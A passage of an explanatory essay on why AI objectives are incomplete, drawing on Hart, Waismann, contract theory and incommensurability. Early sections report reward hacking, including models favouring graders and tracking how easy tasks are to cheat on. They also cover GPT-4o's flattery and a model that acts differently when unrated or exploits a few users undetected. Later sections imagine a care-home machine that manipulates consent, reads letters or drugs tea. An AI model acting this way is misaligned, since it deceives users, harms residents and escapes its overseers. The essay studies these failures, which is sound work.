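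To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one trained to cheat.

The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results do not describe the model OpenAI released, and they cover only coding and a few tests of honesty. But newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, during training, Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of how easy each task would be to cheat on. A machine trained on people's approval of how happy it makes them could likewise learn to pursue the approval, and might treat people quite differently once nobody was rating it.

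### Learning after deployment

Defenders of value learning can reply that a machine does not have to learn everything before people start using it. Hibbard's 2004 design had this advantage over a fixed recogniser, and assistance games are supposed to work this way too. The GPT-4o update is partly an example of this approach working, since OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days.

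The machine can keep learning only if evidence of the harm reaches it or its developers. Ratings collected at the end of a conversation will not show that a restaurant failed a year later. OpenAI admitted a similar problem with GPT-4o, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Developers could ask some users months later whether the advice had helped, although this would be slower and more expensive.

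The machine also has to be able to learn the missing value once it has the evidence. Someone had to add distance from people to the robot arm's possible goals. Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a machine to detect when it needs such help. Using one method of inference, a robot with a complete model should nearly always obey a person's first order, because it has no other evidence about what she wants. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should defer to her while people look for what is missing.

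People also have to keep giving new feedback as the machine changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

Finally, the people who supply the feedback must remain free to object, and the machine must not prevent them from changing it. These conditions held for GPT-4o. The model could not stop OpenAI from restoring the old version, and its faults were obvious enough for the company to act over a weekend. A model that had learned to exploit only 2% of its users would be much harder to catch, because most users would have nothing to complain about and those it harmed would be giving it a thumbs-up.

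## Whether incompleteness is inherent or practical

OpenAI could repair GPT-4o once people noticed its flattery, but that does not show whether anyone could close every gap in advance. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, calls it impossible to specify an objective completely and correctly. A statement like this can mean several things:

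- The text claim: no finite text settles every case as its authors would want.
- The fact claim: there is no complete fact about human wellbeing for a text to record.
- The harm claim: any gap in the text leads to serious harm.

The text claim needs the words "as its authors would want" because a finite text such as "Always do nothing" can settle every case. A computer program also produces some behaviour in every situation, even if it only stops. A gap in a specification is therefore a case where the machine will do something but nobody has made sure it is the right thing.

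Each claim can be true while the others are false. Suppose a care home hires a gardener to keep its grounds tidy. The text claim is true, because no contract could list everything the gardener should avoid, such as burning leaves under the bedroom windows. The other claims are false, because the residents have definite views about smoke and the gardener knows not to light the fire.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes research on how far a donor's liver should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys put the organ at risk. One possible rule ranks all patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. This rule settles every allocation, but there may be no fact about how large the penalty should be, and several sizes might work well.

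A missing instruction can cause harm even when complete instructions are possible. For example, a drug might be safe only at one dose, by mouth, once a week. Those instructions fit on a label and record a definite medical fact, but leaving out any part of them could seriously harm a patient.

LaCroix accepts the claim about text but does not conclude that disaster follows. On this account, the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

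### Why contracts have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objective people give a machine to a contract. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Economists have several explanations for why real contracts fall short of this:

- Nobody foresees every event.
- Negotiating and writing terms takes time and money, so a term that might matter once in a century is seldom worth the trouble.
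- Some terms would be useless because a court could not check whether anyone had broken them.
- The parties may not yet have decided what they want, or may expect to know more later.

More effort or computing power would help with some of these. Drafting is the clearest case, since a language model can write a thousand clauses in an afternoon, although somebody still has to find out how they interact. Machines should also foresee more, because they can simulate many more situations than a lawyer can imagine. Better sensors would make some terms easier to check, but not always in a way people would accept. For example, cameras in every bedroom could show whether carers were gentle, but most residents would not want them there.

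Computing power is of little use when the parties have not made up their minds, because a machine can help them think but there is no decision for it to look up.

Contracts nevertheless work tolerably well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to institutions such as culture and law, which supply implied terms that bind the parties although nobody wrote them down. They propose research on machines that can connect an incomplete objective to these institutions as people do. Their comparison therefore supports the text claim, but counts against the harm claim wherever such institutions exist and the machine respects them.

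### Cases the authors never imagined

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a deeper reason to expect gaps, which he called open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor any other fact determines whether it applies. Waismann imagined a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. People have never had to decide whether to call such a creature a cat.

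More realistic cases arise when technology separates things that used to go together. One woman can now produce an egg, another carry the child and a third raise it. "Mother" was not a particularly vague word before this was possible, but its past use does not determine which of them is the real mother.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which more precise rules can remove. People who disagree about whether a man is tall can agree that anyone at least 1.835 metres in height counts as tall. They cannot prepare for open texture this way, because they do not know where the next doubt will come from. Suppose an instruction requires the care home's machine to help residents spend time with their friends, and one resident spends every evening talking to a chatbot that she calls her best friend. Whoever wrote the instruction may have assumed that friends are people without considering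 an alternative.

One objection is that science settles the boundaries of some words. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, whatever surprising properties a sample may have. If pleasure turned out to be a single kind of brain state, science might settle what counts as pleasure too. Science is less likely to settle what counts as friendship or consent, which people did not define by looking for a hidden physical nature. Shapiro and Roberts add that how people classify things depends on their purpose. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges.

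Another objection, from *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, is that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Someone who sees a cat grow to the size of a house may only need to know more about it. This is a fair criticism of the cat example, but it does not seem to apply to the word "mother". A person could know every biological and personal detail of the three women's case and still not know which of them the word refers to.

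### Undecided aims

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the idea of open texture to law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The rule clearly excludes cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car.

Hart attributes such doubts to two handicaps, besides the limits of language. Legislators do not know every combination of circumstances the future will bring, and so their aims are partly undecided. They have chosen peace and quiet over motor traffic, but have not decided whether it also outweighs the pleasure of children with toy cars, because nobody has raised the question. Even a perfect scan of their brains might therefore find no answer on that question.

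Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann were describing different things, and that Hart's open texture is closer to ordinary vagueness. Legal scholars disagree about this, and Hart's later remarks support both readings. Hart's argument about undecided aims does not depend on which reading is right, because it would apply even to rules written in a perfectly precise language.

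Hart accepts that complete rules would be possible in a world with a limited number of features, all of them known. But even in a small world of this kind, with 40 features that can each be present or absent, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and legislators deciding one every second would take about 35,000 years. A computer could list the combinations in hours. It could also extend a sample of the legislators' decisions to the rest, but they would then be relying on its extrapolation for cases they had never considered.

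Legislators can fix a word's meaning in advance. A ban on "anything with wheels and a motor" settles whether a toy car is banned, but it also bans electric wheelchairs. Hart objects that this approach decides future cases "in the dark", which an instruction-level specification does deliberately.

The problem is more serious for some rules than for others. Hart points out that a rule against killing works well because very few circumstances outweigh the importance of a life, and people can list the main exceptions, such as self-defence. Negligence law has to rely on a standard of reasonable care because what counts as reasonable varies so much. "Do not operate on someone who refuses" resembles the rule against killing, whereas "make the residents happy" resembles the standard of care. People may therefore be able to specify some important precautions almost completely, even if they can never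 do the same for the goal.

### Machines that create new cases

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that powerful AI makes these difficulties worse because it changes the world its specification was written for. Suppose designers require a machine to obtain consent, which they define as explicit approval. The machine later becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. It has not threatened or lied to anyone, but it has cultivated their trust because trusting users are easier to assist. The designers' definition does not require approval to be free from manipulation, because they had no need to specify this when they wrote it.

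Spizzirri thinks retraining on newer data would not solve this, since the data would still use the old concepts. That seems too strong. Shapiro and Roberts describe how people faced with a new case can decide it, let a word acquire two senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". Newer data can include those terms. Delay is the more serious concern, because a machine may change its users' lives faster than they develop words for what is happening.

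Spizzirri's main conclusion applies only when people stop updating a specification in response to its results. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. The paper presents its argument as a case against known methods, not as proof that no fixed method could work.

### Options that cannot be ranked

The fact claim concerns wellbeing itself. The woman from the earlier example can have a successful career abroad or stay near her friends, and after careful thought she finds neither life better. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one, such as an extra £500 a year for going abroad, should make her choose it. If she still finds neither better, they were not equal. Wang calls such options incommensurable.

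The classic example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much his mother would suffer, because he would still have to decide how such different things compare.

Spizzirri, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, concludes that fundamental values have no correct weights. But a choice between different kinds of value can still be easy. Wang gives the example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake, which have little in common, yet nobody would hesitate between them. Whether two options can be ranked depends on the particular options, so the difficulty may affect only some of a machine's decisions.

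Incommensurable options do not establish the fact claim by themselves either. A complete account of the woman's wellbeing could include the fact that neither life is better, and a text could record it. Such options do rule out a complete ranking, which a machine needs if it maximises a single score. The impossibility results about populations are also a problem for complete rankings.

Spizzirri replies that the machine must still choose. It could apply a hidden weighting, pick at random or ask a person. Wang thinks a random choice is entirely appropriate when the options are holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. A coin toss seems wrong for Sartre's student, but the machine can leave that decision to him. Leaving the decision to people is harder when the machine must act before anyone can answer, or when the decision affects many people who disagree.

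Current training methods may also hide cases where people think neither option is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally collect preferences by making people choose one of two alternatives. If a third of people would have answered "neither is better", the data will not show it. Developers could add that option, but some people would choose it just because they were tired or had not read the answers.

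### Preferences that people create or change

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests a more direct reason to doubt that there is a complete fact. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes her view that when people's existing reasons favour neither option, they can create new reasons by committing to something about one of the options. The woman might decide to be someone who stays close to her friends, and this commitment would give her a new reason to stay.

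If Chang is right, there is no fact about which life is better for the woman before she decides. A machine might predict her decision correctly, but the prediction would not describe a reason she already had. If the machine decided for her, she might never commit herself to either life. An instruction to leave such choices to the person would be short, but the choices are hard to recognise, since not every hesitation, such as one over what to have for lunch, is about who to become.

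Preferences also change without anyone choosing to change them. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian develops dementia, moves into a care home and now asks for sausages whenever she smells them. She would once have been appalled, but she enjoys them and no longer remembers her objection.

A fact can change and still be definite. The temperature outside changes all day but has a definite value at every moment. If changing tastes were the only problem, people could keep the specification up to date. But in the woman's case, both sets of preferences are known, and someone still has to decide which should count. The problem is greater when the machine's own actions determine which preferences people will have, because the machine cannot simply serve future preferences that it can choose.

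### The reply that wellbeing is definite

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, reject this argument and hold that when a question seems to have no answer, we simply don't know the answer. On their view, either the career or the friends would be better for the woman, or the two are exactly equal, but she cannot tell which. Wang disagrees and describes epistemicism as a minority position.

Epistemicists have a good answer to the test with the extra £500. Suppose the career is worth 3 units less to her than staying, but she can judge such differences only to within 10 units. If the extra money is worth 1 unit, it will leave her as undecided as before, even though staying is better with or without it. The test therefore cannot distinguish incommensurable options from options that are hard to judge. Wang's point about perfect predictions is stronger, but an epistemicist can reply that someone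 could know all the consequences and still not know how much they matter.

Hedonists have a particular reason to take this side. If only pleasure counts, then of any two lives, either one contains more pleasure or both contain the same amount. Whether there is a fact about which life is better therefore depends partly on which theory of wellbeing is correct. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later paper, also considers semantic indeterminism, the view that a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about it. On that view, "wellbeing" may have no exact boundary because people have never agreed on one. The paper notes that this leaves the hard cases for designers or the people affected to settle.

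The dispute matters in practice. If there is a definite answer, a machine that has studied thousands of similar lives might find it and advise the woman better than she could advise herself. Otherwise, an equally confident recommendation might only reflect the weights its designers happened to choose, and she could not tell the difference by reading it. Even if a definite answer exists, it cannot help complete a written specification unless someone can discover it.

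### When a gap does harm

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the surroundings and what the machine can do. Under their test, a specification has a potentially serious defect if people would find at least one of the plans it scores highest unacceptable.

Suppose the care home's machine has to maximise the enjoyment that residents report. The objective mentions neither privacy nor consent.

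| Plan | What the machine needs | Score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present timetable | Nothing new | 50 | Yes |
| Start a choir | Control of the timetable | 60 | Yes |
| Arrange weekly garden visits | Control of the timetable | 65 | Yes |
| Read residents' letters to learn their tastes | Access to the post | 80 | No |
| Put a sedative in the tea | Access to medicines | 95 | No |

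A home might instruct a machine to make its residents happy but leave out some precautions. If the machine controls only the timetable, it schedules garden visits, and the missing precautions do no harm. With the same objective, it reads residents' letters if it has access to the post, and drugs their tea if it has access to medicines. The home could prevent this harm by restricting the machine's access, without adding the missing precautions to the instruction.

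Failing the test does not mean harm will occur, since a separate safeguard might block the plan. The machine's scores also don't have to match people's own, since doubling every score and adding 10 would leave its choice unchanged. Sienicki and Sienicki also prove that if the machine's scores are only slightly wrong for every possible plan, the plan it chooses can be only slightly worse than the best one by people's own scores, as in the earlier case of a score that was never more than 0.05 out. They add that this guarantee is of little use if people's own scores leave out a critical limit.

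The acceptable-set view and the fragility thesis are mostly about different situations, so they contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Yudkowsky was concerned with minds powerful enough to shape the whole future. In the care home, each new ability gives the machine more plans to choose from. The highest available score can only stay the same or rise, but the plan that earns it may not be acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in effect study a machine that can make every trade-off its resources allow, and omitted values fall to their minimum under that condition. The more options a machine has, the less reassuring the acceptable-set view is and the more worrying the fragility thesis becomes.

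Someone also has to determine which plans are acceptable, and the boundaries of that set are unclear too. This is still easier than ranking every outcome, because a machine can keep away from the boundaries. Hart notes that people can recognise extremely unfair prices in advance, even if they cannot define a fair one. Similarly, a machine does not need an exact line between persuasion and manipulation if it stays well clear of sedation and flattery. It would have to reject some good plans near a boundary, and it might not detect that a new kind of plan is close to one.

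How much this matters depends on what people expect from AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) contrasts a minimalist aim of tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes with a maximalist aim of following the correct or best scheme. If the fact claim is true, the maximalist aim may be impossible, but the minimalist aim is still possible. Gabriel thinks people may eventually want more than the minimum, because a safe and reliable system could still fall far short of what they want.

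### Asking what people would want on reflection

Designers could try describing how to find people's values instead of writing them out. One such indirect specification is "Do what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it carefully." In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition.

This approach has the advantages that it does not require a list of goods and that it allows for people being wrong about what they want now. If epistemicists are right about wellbeing, careful reflection is also a sensible way to look for the answer.

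But the instruction leaves important choices open. The woman with dementia would probably refuse the sausages if reflecting means recovering her memories, but she would probably eat them if it means giving her present self more information about sausages. The designers have to specify which improvements count as reflection, or let the machine decide.

The designers also have to decide whose values to use and what to do about disagreement, as with Muehlhauser and Helm's similar suggestion. The result of reflection may depend on the order in which people hear the arguments, so a machine that arranges the order could influence the result. Since nobody has reflected for a thousand years, the machine has to estimate the outcome from what people do and say now, subject to the limits on inferring goals from behaviour. The designers should therefore also state what the machine may do to improve its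 estimate, and how it should act while that estimate is uncertain.

Gabriel makes a similar objection to learning values from examples of good conduct. Somebody still has to choose the moral experts or the data, and decide whether to exclude people whose behaviour is plainly unethical. Observing what people do or believe cannot settle these choices, because people could be mistaken.

### Filling gaps as courts do

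Another indirect approach is to have the machine supply implied terms. English courts may add a term to a contract if it is so obvious that it goes without saying, or if the contract would not work without it. "Do not read the residents' letters" would count as obvious. A language model that has learned a society's customs could recognise thousands of such terms without anyone listing them.

Customs help less with new cases, such as the resident whose best friend is a chatbot. Hart thought that judges in such cases exercise discretion and partly make the law. His critic Ronald Dworkin illustrated strong discretion with a sergeant told to pick any five men for a patrol. A sergeant told to take the five most experienced men also has to use his judgement, but he has a standard to follow.

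Shiner (2011) argues in *Hart on Judicial Discretion* that judges, unlike the sergeant, do not have a free choice, because a court has to respect its earlier decisions and sets precedents for later ones. Shiner also uses the idea that rules distribute power. A parent who tells a child to go out and have fun gives up nearly all control of the afternoon, while one who names the street, the time to come home and the hours for phoning keeps most of it. Similarly, designers who replace detailed rules with "act reasonably" give the machine more power to decide what they meant.

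A machine that fills gaps in its instructions the way a court does still needs a written framework. Its designers must state which community's customs apply, which earlier decisions bind it, who can overrule it, and how cautious it should be in a case without precedent. A machine might also apply a bad decision to a million people before anyone appeals, whereas a court usually decides one dispute at a time and a higher court can reverse its decision.

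No further set of instructions would remove the need for judgement. Hart observes that rules of interpretation are themselves written in general words, which also need interpreting. This is a good argument that no text can be complete, but an incomplete text can still be workable. Courts decide cases despite the same problem because judges share enough understanding of ordinary life to know when to stop asking for definitions. Indirect specification shortens the text by relying more on its reader, so its success depends on whether the machine understands people and acts on that understanding.

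### The arguments compared

In this table, a difficulty is "inherent" if more effort or computing power would not remove it, and "practical" if either could remove or greatly reduce it.

| Argument | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps arise because foresight and drafting are costly | Practical | Gaps remain just as common when drafters have far more time and computing power |
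| General words meet cases that their past use does not settle | Inherent in an open-ended world | Definitions of words such as "friend" and "consent" need no amendment as technology changes |
| People have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined | Inherent until they consider them | People's answers about unfamiliar cases, given in advance, hold up when the cases arise |
| Some lives cannot be ranked against each other | Disputed | With better information, small improvements start to settle people's hard choices |
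| Choosing can create the reason for a choice | Disputed | People regularly find that their commitments matched reasons they already had |
| Preferences change | Practical if people can update the specification; disputed if the machine causes the change | People agree, before and after a change, on which preferences should count |
| No complete ranking of populations meets every plausible condition | Inherent for complete rankings | Someone finds an error in the proofs or a convincing reason to drop a condition |
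| A slightly wrong objective destroys nearly all value | Disputed | Machines with known omissions keep choosing acceptable plans as their options multiply |
| A gap is harmless if the machine's choices stay acceptable, so limits on its options can prevent harm | Practical, but harder for powerful machines | Machines with narrow tasks and little access still often find unacceptable plans |
| Indirect specification still requires written choices | Inherent | Different reasonable choices about whose reflection or customs count lead to the same conduct |
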